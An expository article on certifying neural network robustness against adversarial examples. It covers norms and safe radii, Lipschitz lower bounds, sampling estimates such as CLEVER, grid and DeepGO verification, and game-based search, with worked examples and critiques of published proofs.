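# Deterministic Bounds and Sampling Estimates of Neural Network Robustness

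## What a claim about robustness asserts

A neural network classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns a score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. For many networks, a very small change to the numbers can change the answer, and the changed input is called an adversarial example. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, trace the problem to spam filtering, where senders altered their messages to get past the filter. It reached deep learning when researchers showed that image networks misclassify, with high confidence, pictures altered in ways nobody can see. Wu (2020), in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, gives an example in which changing one pixel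 of a road-sign image changes the answer from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight".

The distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example is the safe radius. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) call it the maximum safe radius in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. A claim about it has to specify the network, the input, a way of measuring distance, and a number. The claim applies only to that input, so a large radius around one photograph implies nothing about another. A figure for the whole network comes only from averaging over many inputs.

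### Distances and a small example

Most work in the field measures the size of a change with one of three norms. L1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes to the individual numbers, L2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and L-infinity is the size of the largest single change. The choice of norm can reverse which of two changes counts as larger. In a greyscale image of 784 pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), brightening every pixel by 0.01 is a change of 0.01 in L-infinity, 0.28 in L2 and 7.84 in L1. Flipping one pixel from black to white is a change of 1 in all three. The brightening is therefore one hundredth the size of the flip in L-infinity but nearly eight times its size in L1.

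None of these norms measures whether the picture still shows the same thing, which is what people care about. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) requires, as part of its definition, that a person would still classify an adversarial example as before. No program can ask a person about millions of inputs, so researchers assume that two inputs a very small distance apart look the same. This assumption fails at large radii. For some classifiers that Hein and Andriushchenko trained, the change needed to alter the answer was so large that the picture showed a different class, so a different answer was correct.

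A classifier with two input numbers illustrates the definitions. The margin is the score of the chosen class minus the score of the runner-up, and the answer changes when the margin drops below zero. Let the margin be 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4, which equals 1 at the input (0.6, 0.8). How far must the input move to bring the margin down to zero?

In L1, a unit of change counts the same whichever number it is applied to, so all of the change should go to x₂, which has the larger weight. In L-infinity, only the largest change counts, so both numbers should move by the full amount. In L2, the best change is proportional to the weights.

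| Norm of the change | Steepest slope of the margin | Safe radius | Nearest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4 (the largest weight) | 1/4 = 0.25 | lower x₂ by 0.25 |
| L2 | 5 (the Euclidean length of the weights) | 1/5 = 0.2 | lower x₁ by 0.12 and x₂ by 0.16 |
| L-infinity | 7 (the sum of the weights) | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | lower both by 1/7 |

At each of these nearest points the two classes tie, and any further step in the same direction changes the predicted class. Hein and Andriushchenko show that, in general, if the change is measured in the p-norm, the slope is the q-norm of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For linear classifiers, the margin divided by that slope is exactly the safe radius. All three radii describe the same input and boundary, so a radius cannot be interpreted without its norm.

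### One point or every point

Suppose someone who doesn't know that the true safe radius is 0.2 tries the input (0.45, 0.6). The margin there is −0.25, so the network's answer has changed, and the point lies 0.25 from the original input in L2 distance. This proves that the safe radius is at most 0.25. The upper bound is loose but certain, and anyone can check it by running the network once.

A lower bound is a distance within which there is certainly no adversarial example. A lower bound of 0.19 for the same input is therefore a claim about all of the infinitely many points in a disc of that radius. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) define both bounds formally in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and note that any successful attack yields an upper bound, while a lower bound is hard to obtain.

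Testing many points does not show that every point within a given distance is safe. At an L2 distance of 0.21, just past the safe radius, about one direction in ten leads to an adversarial example in the two-number classifier. If the weights are spread over 784 inputs, with the same margin of 1 and slope of 5, fewer than one direction in 10⁴⁰⁰ does. Random sampling will then find only safe points, even though the claim that 0.21 is safe is false. Attack algorithms search far better than random sampling, but they are not optimal either. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, concludes that attacks tend to overestimate the change needed to fool a network, and that a security guarantee needs a lower bound on that change.

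### Margin divided by slope

A limit on how fast the margin changes can support a statement about every point at once. A Lipschitz constant L provides this limit, because the margin differs between any two inputs by at most L times their distance. If the margin at the original input is m, then after a change of size r it is at least m − Lr, which is positive when r is smaller than m/L. No adversarial example can therefore lie closer to the original input than m/L. With more than two classes, the bound is the smallest value of m/L among the rival classes. Weng and colleagues prove this bound for any norm with exponent 1 or more, and extend it to networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

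In the example, the constant for L2 is 5, so the bound is 1/5 = 0.2. The point (0.48, 0.64) lies exactly 0.2 away and has a margin of zero, so the lower bound equals the true radius. They are equal because a linear margin falls at its maximum rate all the way along the direction of steepest descent.

The slope of a deep network's margin varies from place to place, and L must be at least as large as the steepest slope in the region, even if that slope occurs far from the path to the closest adversarial example. Hein and Andriushchenko observe that an ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes, so a constant that holds everywhere would reflect only the transitions. They therefore use the steepest slope inside a ball around the input. This gives better bounds, but the resulting radius can never exceed the radius of the ball. In their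 experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

L is also hard to compute. The usual shortcut is to multiply together a constant for each layer, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that the product is only an upper bound on the whole network's constant. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two inputs by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, and the next layer multiplies the second by 10 and leaves the first unchanged. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but the two layers together multiply both inputs by 10, so the network's constant is only 10.

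Bounding the scores separately has a similar effect. Suppose the two scores in the linear example have weights (6, 8) and (3, 4). Their difference still has weights (3, 4), so the safe radius is still 0.2. But the separate constants are 10 and 5, which add up to 15, and the bound shrinks to 1/15, about 0.067. It shrinks because adding the constants doesn't account for the two scores rising and falling together. Wu and colleagues add the constants of the two classes this way in their bounds.

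These losses are all on the safe side, but an error in the other direction is much worse. If someone takes the slope of the linear margin to be 4 in L2, the division gives a radius of 0.25, and the supposedly safe disc has adversarial examples inside it and another on its rim, at (0.45, 0.6).

A sound method never declares an input safe when it is not, and a complete method always reaches a verdict if given enough time. Division by 15 is sound but incomplete, because it cannot determine whether the input is safe within 0.1, although it is. A program that never declares anything safe is also sound, so it also matters how large a radius a sound method can establish. Huang and colleagues classify methods that replace the network with a simpler, larger set of behaviours as sound but incomplete.

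### Four kinds of result

Published robustness figures rest on four different kinds of evidence, and different observations would show them to be wrong.

A deterministic lower bound is a distance within which adversarial examples have been proved not to exist. A single adversarial example closer than that refutes the bound. The failure can't be due to chance, so there must be a mistake, perhaps a Lipschitz constant that was too small, a bug in the program, or a rounding error in the solver.

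An adversarial example establishes an upper bound, and it is the easiest result to check, because one only has to rerun the network on the input and remeasure its distance from the original. The result is invalid if the network assigns the input to the original class, or if the input was never legitimate (for example, if it has a pixel brighter than white). If someone finds a closer adversarial example, the old bound is still true but no longer the best available.

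High-probability certificates are computed from random samples and are wrong with at most a stated probability, say one in a thousand. The best-known method for producing them is randomized smoothing, which certifies a version of the network averaged over random noise. The probability is over the draw of the samples, since an unlucky draw can produce a certified radius that is too large. An adversarial example inside that radius shows that the certificate is false, but the stated probability allows for some false certificates. Someone who certifies 10,000 inputs at one in a thousand may get about ten. A failure rate above the stated probability over many independent runs would discredit the procedure.

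The weakest kind is an estimate with no guarantee. CLEVER, the score that Weng and colleagues propose, samples the slope of the margin at random points near the input, estimates the steepest slope with extreme value statistics, and divides the margin by that estimate. It gives no probability of error. Goodfellow objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". On the linear margin, every sampled slope is 5 and the estimate is exact. Goodfellow's construction adds a step that rounds each input number to one of 255 levels. With that step, the sampled slopes are all zero and the estimate is computed as if the margin were constant, although the true radius has hardly changed.

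An estimate like this is harder to refute. An adversarial example inside the estimated radius shows that the estimate was too high for that input, but the method never guaranteed that it wouldn't be. Only a comparison with known radii on many inputs can show how far to trust the method. Huang and colleagues list CLEVER among approaches with statistical guarantees, but in the same passage they report Goodfellow's view that it has a soundness problem. On that evidence, CLEVER should be classed as an estimate instead.

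### Search with a guarantee

Dividing the margin by the slope gives a single number, which is often small for a deep network. Search can improve on it by examining many changed inputs in a sensible order. Two classical search algorithms are relevant here.

A* search finds the shortest route to a goal. Suppose a driver can reach the goal through town A or town B. The start is 2 km from A and 4 km from B. The road to the goal is 6 km from A and 3 km from B. The driver doesn't know these last two distances yet, but a map gives the straight-line distances to the goal, which are 4 km from A and 3 km from B. For each town, A* adds the distance from the start to the estimated distance remaining, which gives 2 + 4 = 6 km through A and 4 + 3 = 7 km through B. It explores A first because that total is smaller, and finds that the full route through A is 8 km. Since the estimate through B is only 7 km,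 it then explores B and reaches the goal in 7 km. It stops there because no remaining route can be shorter.

The straight-line distance is an admissible heuristic, meaning that it never exceeds the true remaining distance. The smallest total on the list is therefore always a lower bound on the length of the shortest route. It was 6 km after the first step and 7 km after the second. If the map had wrongly put B at 9 km from the goal, the total through B would have been 13 km, and A* would have returned the 8 km route as the shortest. Because that route exists, 8 km would still be an upper bound on the shortest length, but it would no longer be a lower bound.

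For robustness, the distance driven becomes the size of the change already made to the input, and the heuristic is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. In the linear example under L1, changes to single numbers add up if they all go in the same direction. If each move lowers one number by 0.05, lowering x₂ leaves a margin of 0.8 and at least 0.8/4 = 0.2 still to go, for a total of 0.25. Lowering x₁ leaves a margin of 0.85 and a total of 0.2625. A* therefore keeps lowering x₂ and reaches the tie after five moves, at a distance of 0.25. Wu and colleagues use a heuristic of this form, with the constants of two classes added, when both players in their game are looking for the nearest adversarial example.

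Alpha-beta pruning applies to searches in which an opponent works against the searcher. In a simple two-move game, for example, Ann picks one of two boxes and then Bob picks a number from it. Ann wants a large number and Bob wants a small one. The left box holds 3 and 5, so Bob would take the 3, and Ann is sure of 3 if she picks that box. The first number she sees in the right box is 2. She can stop looking there because Bob would never let her have more than 2, so she picks the left box and the game is worth 3. The algorithm keeps two running values, alpha for what Ann can already secure (3) and beta for the most Bob would allow in the box being inspected (2). It abandons a box as soon as beta is no larger than alpha, which saves work without changing the value of the game.

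If Ann also wanted a small number, she could not stop at the 2, because the right box might hold a 1. The cooperative game of Wu and colleagues differs from the competitive game in the same way. In both, one player chooses the part of the input to change and the other changes it, but in the competitive game the chooser tries to keep adversarial examples far away. In the linear example, an opponent who allows changes only to x₁ raises the L1 distance an attacker needs from 0.25 to 1/3.

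## From a Lipschitz constant to a finite search

One run of the network proves that a ball around the input contains no adversarial examples. Another run can prove the same of a ball around any other point that the network assigns to the original class. If these balls cover a region, the whole region contains no adversarial examples, so a finite number of runs can support a claim about infinitely many inputs.

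The radius of each ball is again the margin divided by a constant. Wu and colleagues add the chosen class's Lipschitz constant to each rival's and use the largest sum, called M here. Suppose the input is the single number 0.5, the margin there is 1, and M is 10. One run proves that the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 is safe. If the margin is also 1 at 0.3 and at 0.7, two more runs extend the interval to 0.2–0.8, which triples the radius. But if the margin at 0.7 is only 0.5, the ball there starts at 0.65, and the gap between 0.6 and 0.65 needs another run.

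### A grid of test points

Wu and colleagues fix the points in advance. Their grid consists of all inputs that differ from the original by a whole multiple of τ in each coordinate. The inputs furthest from the grid are the centres of its cells. The distance from a centre to a corner of its cell is the half-grid width, ½(n·τᵏ)^(1/k), where n is the number of coordinates and k is the exponent of the norm. In L2 this is half the diagonal of a cell, and in L-infinity it is τ/2.

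A computer can find the nearest adversarial example on the grid by checking finitely many points. By the theorem in the 2018 version of the paper (a journal version followed in 2020), the safe radius is at most the distance to that example and at least that distance minus the half-grid width. This holds if a Lipschitz constant is known and if, at every grid point within the search radius d, the margin of the class the network chooses there is at least M times the half-grid width.

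The proof has four steps:

1. Grid points are themselves inputs, so the nearest adversarial example on the grid is at least as far away as the nearest one anywhere.
2. Every input in the search ball lies within the half-grid width of some grid point.
3. Moving away from a grid point by the half-grid width lowers its margin by at most M times that width. The condition makes the margin at least this large, so the network's answer cannot change on the way.
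4. Take the nearest adversarial example, which may lie off the grid. There is a grid point within the half-grid width of it, and the network gives the same wrong answer there. That grid point is further from the original than the adversarial example by at most the half-grid width.

Step 2 has a small gap because the proof uses the corners of the cell that contains the input, and some of those corners can lie outside the search ball. For example, with two input numbers, a spacing of 1 and an L2 radius of 1, the ball contains only the original point and its four neighbours. The point (0.707, 0.707) on the rim is 0.765 away from the nearest of these five points, which is more than the half-grid width of 0.707. Checking grid points up to one half-grid width outside the ball closes the gap.

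### What the margin condition excludes

Step 3 is a bigger problem, because it implies that the ball contains no adversarial example for the grid to approximate. If the answer is constant around every grid point, and these neighbourhoods together cover the ball, then the answer is constant over the whole ball.

To check this, suppose the search ball contains an input of another class, and move in a straight line from the original input to it. The original class has the highest score at the start but not at the end, and the scores change continuously, so somewhere on the line it ties with a rival for first place. Some grid point lies within the half-grid width of this tie. The class that the network chooses at that grid point has a margin of zero or less at the tie, because no class is ahead there. Moving from the tie to the grid point can raise this margin by at most M times the half-grid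 width, so the margin at the grid point is no larger than the minimum that the condition sets.

The argument covers every case except exact equality. In that case, the tie would have to lie exactly half a grid width from the grid point, and the margin would have to fall at the full rate M all the way to it. This can happen with one input number, a linear margin and a class boundary midway between two grid points, but even the smallest shift of the boundary rules it out.

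So the theorem is true but has almost no content. When the condition holds with a margin, the ball contains no adversarial example. In that case, Wu and colleagues define both distances as a value just above d, so the two are equal by definition. When the ball does contain an adversarial example, the condition fails and the theorem gives no error bound.

At the input (0.6, 0.8), the linear classifier with margin 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4 shows the effect of using the error bound anyway. If the runner-up's score is constant, M in L-infinity is 7 and the true safe radius is 1/7, or about 0.143.

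| | Spacing 0.1 | Spacing 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-grid width | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Margin the condition requires | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| Smallest margin at a grid point within 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Nearest adversarial grid point | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Interval from the error bound | 0.15 to 0.2 | 0.125 to 0.15 |

With a spacing of 0.1, the interval does not contain the true radius, because lowering both numbers by 0.145 gives an adversarial example within the supposedly safe distance of 0.15. With a spacing of 0.05, the interval is correct, but proving it needs a separate argument because the theorem's condition fails at the adversarial grid point. The condition holds at all 25 grid points within 0.1, and their neighbourhoods extend to 0.125, so 0.125 is a valid lower bound. The adversarial grid point at 0.15 gives the upper bound.

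The same reasoning works for any network with a known Lipschitz constant. The largest ball on which every grid point's margin is strictly greater than M times the half-grid width gives a valid lower bound, and any adversarial grid point gives a valid upper bound. However, the two bounds are no longer guaranteed to differ by at most the half-grid width. They do converge as the grid becomes finer. On any ball smaller than the safe radius, the margin has a positive minimum, so the condition holds there once τ is small enough, and a fine enough grid also has points in the adversarial region close to its nearest edge. But nobody can tell in advance how small τ must be, because that minimum is unknown. Wu and colleagues attach the same condition to their theorem on feature robustness, so it has the same limitation.

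### The cost for an image

For a greyscale image of 784 pixels, the half-grid width is 392τ in L1, 14τ in L2 and τ/2 in L-infinity. Wu and colleagues measure the margin between probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1, and the condition in L2 therefore requires 14τM to be at most 1. If M were 10, τ could be at most about 0.007, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

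The number of grid points is far worse. A grid of spacing 0.05 over an L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 has five values per coordinate, which gives 25 points for the two-number classifier and 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, for the image. Some of these points have pixels darker than black or brighter than white. Clipping them to valid values still leaves at least three values per pixel, so at least 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, points remain. Wu and colleagues prove that the time to solve their game on the grid is polynomial in d/τ and exponential in the number of input dimensions.

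Placing the points more cleverly doesn't remove the problem. In any norm, halving the radius of a ball in n dimensions divides its volume by 2ⁿ. Suppose one run proves robustness within a certain radius of a 784-dimensional image, and no point nearby has a larger margin. Covering a ball of twice that radius then takes at least 2⁷⁸⁴ runs, or about 10²³⁶. Halving M also doubles the radius but needs no extra runs, so for images a better constant helps far more than a longer search.

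### Where a sound constant comes from

Wu and colleagues assume that a Lipschitz constant is available, and note that a loose one is easy to compute. It is the product of the layers' constants. In the L2 norm, a fully connected or convolutional layer stretches distances by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and each activation function (the nonlinear step after a layer) has its own constant. Earlier papers gave a constant of 1 for both the sigmoid function and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, but Luo and colleagues correct these to the exact values, 1/4 and 1/2. The old values still give a valid bound, but a looser one. Over ten sigmoid layers, using 1 instead of 1/4 makes the product about a million times larger.

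Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, make the product looser still. A block with Lipschitz constant c has a bound of 1 + c once the connection is added. For fifty blocks with c = 1, the product is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, even though no block increases the distance between two inputs before its connection is added.

Computing the singular values can introduce an error in the other direction. Programs usually approximate the largest one by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. This measures how much the matrix stretches one direction, and the matrix stretches no direction by more than its largest singular value. The estimate therefore approaches the true value from below, although Luo and colleagues describe it as an upper-bound estimate. The error shrinks slowly when the second-largest singular value is close to the largest,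 for example 0.9 times as large. A sound product has to include an allowance for this error.

Computing the exact constant of a whole network is NP-hard, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of such problems, even a good approximation is out of reach in general. The 2026 review by Luo and colleagues therefore describes a choice between cheap, loose bounds and expensive, tight ones:

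- SeqLip (2018) takes into account that the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most. If these directions were random and independent, the product for L wide layers would shrink by a factor of about π^(L−1). The layers of a trained network are not independent, so this factor is not a bound.
- LipSDP (2019) uses only the fact that the slope of an activation function stays between two limits. This turns the search for an upper bound into a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle.
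- LipMIP (2020) computes the exact constant of a ReLU network over a bounded region in L1 and L-infinity. It does so by integer programming, at a much higher cost.

Local bounds help more when the region is small. Fast-Lip, from another 2018 paper led by Weng, first bounds the input to every ReLU unit over the ball of interest. These bounds show that some units stay on throughout the ball and others stay off, so only the remaining units leave the slope uncertain. For example, the network 5·ReLU(x + 1) − 5·ReLU(x + 2) has layer norms whose product is 10, while its steepest slope anywhere has size 5, between x = −2 and x = −1. For x between 0 and 1, both units are on and their slopes cancel, so the local Lipschitz constant is 0.

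The dot-product attention layers in transformers, the networks behind current language models, have no global Lipschitz constant, because their slope grows without limit as the input grows. Only local bounds, which hold inside a ball, are available, and they are large. Luo and colleagues quote a 2024 bound with a factor of s(s + 1) for a sequence of s items, which is 10,100 for a sequence of 100. The bound also depends on the sizes of the input and the weights. Another 2024 result improves the dependence on sequence length by about √s, and a 2025 result tightens the bound further by using the attention weights at the input.

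Designers can also make the constant small from the start. An orthogonal weight matrix preserves L2 lengths, so its constant is exactly 1. With suitable activation functions, a network of such layers has a constant of at most 1 at any depth. The Cayley transform produces orthogonal matrices directly, and Trockman and Kolter (2021) extended it to convolutions. Other methods only approximate this bound. Spectral normalisation divides each matrix by its largest singular value, but that value is usually estimated by power iteration, so the resulting constant can be slightly above 1. Parseval networks add a training penalty that favours orthogonality but does not guarantee it.

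For a network whose whole output has an L2 Lipschitz constant of 1, Luo and colleagues give a certified radius of the margin divided by √2. Adding the constants of the two classes would mean dividing by 2 instead. Dividing by √2 is valid because the two scores cannot both change by the full amount at once, and it gives a radius 41 per cent larger than dividing by 2.

Constraining the Lipschitz constant makes a network less flexible. Anil and colleagues (2019) showed that a constrained network must preserve the size of its gradients at every layer to remain expressive, and ReLU units don't, because they discard negative values. They proposed sorting the values within small groups instead, which keeps every value. Ordinary training tends to increase the constant. In a 2025 analysis that the review summarises, Luo and colleagues found that noise in the training gradients always contributes to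 growth in the product of the layer norms.

### Choosing each point from the last

A fixed grid is as dense where the margin is large as where it is almost zero. In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) avoid this by using the results so far to choose each new point. Their tool, DeepGO, computes the smallest and largest values that a function of the network's outputs takes over a box of inputs. If the function is the margin of the original class and its minimum is positive, the box is safe.

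Suppose the network's input is a single number. If the margin w has Lipschitz constant K, then w(x) is at least w(y) − K|x − y| for any x and y. Plotted against x, this lower bound is an upside-down V with its peak at y. Each point y where the network has been run gives one such V, and taking the highest V at each x produces a sawtooth curve that lies on or below the margin everywhere. DeepGO runs the network at the lowest point of the sawtooth, which raises the curve there, and repeats.

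Suppose K is 4 and the margin is 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1. The two lines meet at x = 0.375, at a height of −0.5, so an adversarial example is still possible. If a run at 0.375 gives a margin of 1.1, the sawtooth has two low points, both at a height of 0.3. Three runs are therefore enough to show that the margin is positive on the whole interval.

The lowest tooth is a lower bound on the minimum, and the lowest margin observed is an upper bound. DeepGO stops when the two differ by at most a chosen tolerance ε. Unlike the grid theorem's error bound, this guarantee still holds when the region contains an adversarial example, because the two bounds enclose the minimum whatever its sign. Repeating the search on larger and larger boxes gives lower and upper bounds on the safe radius in L-infinity. A box remains undecided only if its minimum is within ε of zero.

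For several inputs, Ruan and colleagues nest the searches. The outer search varies the first number, and for each value it tries, a complete inner search finds the minimum over the remaining numbers. The errors from each level add up, so the total error grows only linearly with the number of inputs, but the numbers of runs multiply. A flat function is the worst case because the teeth stay deep until the points are close together. On an interval of length 1, a flat function needs about K/(2ε) runs, which is 100 for K = 10 and ε = 0.05. Eight nested levels with 100 runs each would need 10¹⁶ runs. Ruan and colleagues also describe an adaptive version that works on all the nested searches at once and always continues with the most promising one.

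They emphasise that the difficulty depends on the number of inputs that vary and not on the number of neurons. This differs from methods that encode every neuron as a constraint. The difficulty still depends partly on the network, however, because the number of runs depends on K, and sound bounds on K tend to grow with depth.

In the first experiment, DeepGO took between 0.4 and 15.1 seconds on each of six networks with two inputs and between 100 and 1,000 neurons. SHERLOCK, which combines local search with integer programming, took up to 9 minutes 48 seconds, and the constraint solver Reluplex timed out on four of the six. Ruan and colleagues took the SHERLOCK and Reluplex times from an earlier paper, which used a more powerful machine than their laptop. Two inputs are close to the best case for a nested search, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the methods would compare on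 images.

The second experiment tested seven networks of 5 to 19 layers on images of handwritten digits, reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. Ruan and colleagues picked four groups of eight pixels by hand and let each pixel in a group take any value from black to white. For an image of a zero, one network's confidence was 99.95 per cent, and it stayed between 74.36 and 99.98 per cent over all settings of one group, so no other class could overtake it. For an image of a nine, another network's confidence could fall to 1.8 per cent, so changing eight pixels was enough to make it misclassify the image. None of the seven networks was safe in every case. Each result covers any change to 8 of the 196 pixels, with the other 188 held fixed.

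The proofs of these guarantees assume that K exceeds the true Lipschitz constant, but DeepGO chooses K with a shortcut that undermines the guarantees. To speed up the search, Ruan and colleagues set K to the steepest slope between neighbouring points already evaluated, multiplied by a factor η greater than 1. They argue that this is harmless because the observed slopes approach the steepest true slope as the points fill the interval, but the points may not fill it.

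Suppose the margin is 1 + x for x between 0 and 1, except for a dip between 0.6 and 0.8 that reaches −1 at 0.7. With η = 2, the runs at 0 and 1 show a slope of 1, so K is 2. The next run is at 0.25, which leaves two intervals with equally low teeth. After a run at 0.4375 in the right-hand interval, every observed slope is still 1, and every tooth to the right of 0.25 lies above 1, the lowest margin found. All further runs therefore fall between 0 and 0.25. The lower bound rises towards 1 although the true minimum is −1, and the search never finds the adversarial examples around 0.7. DeepGO's result is therefore only an estimate with this shortcut, and a proof requires K to be computed from the network's weights by one of the sound methods.

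Later work kept the general approach. *ReachLipBnB* (2022) treats verifying neural networks in control systems as the same kind of minimisation over a set of inputs, and solves it by branch and bound with Lipschitz bounds. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the sawtooth search with the constant from observed slopes, and justifies it by the same limit argument. Wu and colleagues name DeepGO among the tools that can supply the Lipschitz constant for their grid. If the constant comes from observed slopes, the lower bounds their game search computes from it are also estimates.

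## Search as a game with cooperating or competing players

A search program cannot visit every point of the grid, so it has to choose an order. Wu and colleagues frame this choice as a two-player game. They first divide the image into non-overlapping blocks of pixels, called features. In each round, Player I picks a feature and Player II changes one pixel in it by τ, up or down, stopping at black or white if the full step would go further. Play ends when the network assigns the image to a target class fixed in advance, or when the image is further than a limit d from the original. The result is the distance between the final image and the original.

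There are several ways to choose the features. One method ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the network's answer and divides the ranking into groups. Another uses SIFT, an algorithm that finds distinctive points in an image without using the network. A third groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

These rules do not guarantee that play ends, because Player II can raise a pixel and lower it again forever without reaching the target class or the limit. Wu and colleagues nevertheless state that every infinite play can be cut off at some point. The simplest fix is to forbid moves that undo an earlier one. The players can still reach every grid point, because they never need to move a pixel both up and down.

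### The two objectives

Player II tries to minimize the final distance in both games. In the cooperative game, Player I does too, so the value is a minimum over features of a minimum over changes, which is the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid. A single player could make all the choices, and the division into features does not affect the value. In the competitive game, Player I tries to maximize the distance, so the value is a maximum over features of a minimum over changes.

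Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a picture whose features are sky, trees, a cat and grass. For simplicity they count changed pixels, although their proofs do not cover that measure. The nearest adversarial example changes two pixels, so the cooperative value is 2. An attacker confined to one feature needs three pixels in the sky, four in the trees, three in the cat or five in the grass. The feature robustness is 5, because an opponent who chooses the feature will choose the grass. An attacker allowed to change four pixels can fool the network if free to choose them anywhere, but not if confined to the grass. An attacker allowed to change seven can succeed in any feature.

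In a 2020 thesis, Wu suggests using the weakest feature to check the others. If no change of a given size in that feature alters the network's answer, no change of that size in any other single feature does either. This is correct, but it doesn't cover changes spread over several features. In the picture, altering the answer takes three pixels within one of the weakest features, but two pixels in different features are enough.

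Feature robustness also depends on how the image is divided into features. Splitting a feature in two can raise feature robustness but never lower it, because each half gives the attacker fewer options than the whole. If the whole image is one feature, feature robustness equals the safe radius. If every pixel is its own feature, the attacker may change only a single pixel chosen by the opponent, and will often fail however much that pixel changes. A feature robustness value therefore means little unless the reader knows how the image was divided.

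### Choosing a feature once or in every round

In the formal definition of feature robustness, Player II may change any number of pixels in the chosen feature by any amount. Player II can therefore go straight to the nearest adversarial example in that feature, and the feature robustness is the largest such distance across all features. In the game, however, Player II changes only one pixel by τ before Player I chooses again, possibly switching to a different feature.

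Letting Player I switch features can change the distance at which play ends. Suppose the input has two numbers, each its own feature, and becomes adversarial once either number has risen by 2τ. If Player I has to keep to one number, play ends at an L1 distance of 2τ. If Player I may switch, the best choice in the second round is the other number. Both numbers have then risen by τ, so the third move brings the total rise of one of them to 2τ, and play ends at an L1 distance of 3τ.

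Wu and colleagues state a theorem that the value of the competitive game equals the feature robustness on the grid. Their proof relies on the fact that the order of the changes does not affect the final distance, but Player I can also affect which changes are made. In this example, the value of the game is 3τ and the feature robustness is 2τ. The two are equal if Player I chooses a feature once and keeps to it, which Wu and colleagues describe as a simpler variant. Otherwise the value of the game is at least as large as the feature robustness, since Player I can always keep to the best feature.

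Fixing the target class causes a similar problem. For the safe radius, one can solve the game for each wrong class and take the smallest value, but for feature robustness this can give too large a number. Suppose an image of a cat has two features, the sky and the trees. In the sky, it takes one changed pixel to get the image classified as a dog and five to get it classified as a fox. In the trees, it takes five for the dog and one for the fox. An attacker who accepts any wrong class needs only one pixel in either feature. In the targeted games, however, Player I picks the trees when the target is the dog and the sky when it is the fox, so each game has a value of 5.

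### How much each proof has to cover

Suppose there are 10 features of 10 pixels each, so Player II has 20 moves in every feature, and each play lasts three rounds.

| Claim about the value | What proves it | Plays to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, upper bound | one play that ends in an adversarial example | 1 |
| Cooperative, lower bound | every feature with every move | (10 × 20)³ = 8,000,000 |
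| Competitive, lower bound | one strategy for Player I with every reply | 20³ = 8,000 |
| Competitive, upper bound | one reply to every choice of Player I | 10³ = 1,000 |

The competitive lower bound takes a thousand times less computation than the cooperative one because its guarantee is weaker, covering only an attacker whose opponent chooses the features. Player I's strategy can be a fixed rule that picks one feature for each image, since Wu and colleagues prove that neither randomness nor memory of earlier rounds improves it.

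If Player I chooses only once, the lower bound still takes 8,000 plays, but the upper bound takes only 10, one adversarial example for each feature.

Many plays lead to the same image, because the order of the moves does not matter. The 8,000,000 cooperative plays of three rounds end in only 1,333,600 different images, even counting those where one move undoes another, so a program that stores the images it has already checked saves about five sixths of the work. The saving can be far larger when there are few numbers to change. In *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) describe a detector of automated Twitter accounts that uses two numbers, the account's age in days and the number of replies to its tweets. An attacker can raise or lower either number by one at a time, up to 30 times, which gives at most 61 × 61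 = 3,721 different accounts. They instead bound the size of the search by 4³⁰, the number of possible sequences of 30 moves, and calculate that it would take 36 years at a nanosecond per step.

Images have too many pixels for this to be enough. Wu and colleagues estimate the number of plays at roughly 1000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, for small images such as handwritten digits, and at 50000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, for ImageNet photographs.

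### Admissible A*

For the lower bound in the cooperative game, Wu and colleagues use A* search, which works on a list of images that starts with only the original:

1. Take the image with the smallest score off the list. If it is adversarial, stop and return its distance from the original.
2. Otherwise, go through every feature and every pixel in it, and make one new image with the pixel raised by τ and one with it lowered by τ.
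3. Give each new image a score, which is its distance from the original plus its margin divided by M, and add it to the list. Return to step 1.

For a greyscale image of 784 pixels, the first round produces up to 1,568 new images, and the network has to run on each of them.

The heuristic is the margin divided by M, the limit on how fast the margin can fall. As before, the answer cannot change within this radius, so the heuristic never exceeds the distance to the nearest adversarial example, whether or not that example lies on the grid.

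The formula margin/M needs an exception for adversarial examples. There, the margin is the lead of the wrong class, so margin/M is usually positive even though no distance remains to be searched. The heuristic of Kulynych and colleagues avoids this error because it is zero at any input that already has the target class.

In L1, if no move undoes another, each full step adds exactly τ to the distance from the original, and the distances along a route add up to the distance at its end. The smallest score on the list is therefore a lower bound on the grid distance throughout the search, as in the example of the driver choosing between two towns. The search can stop once an adversarial example has the smallest score.

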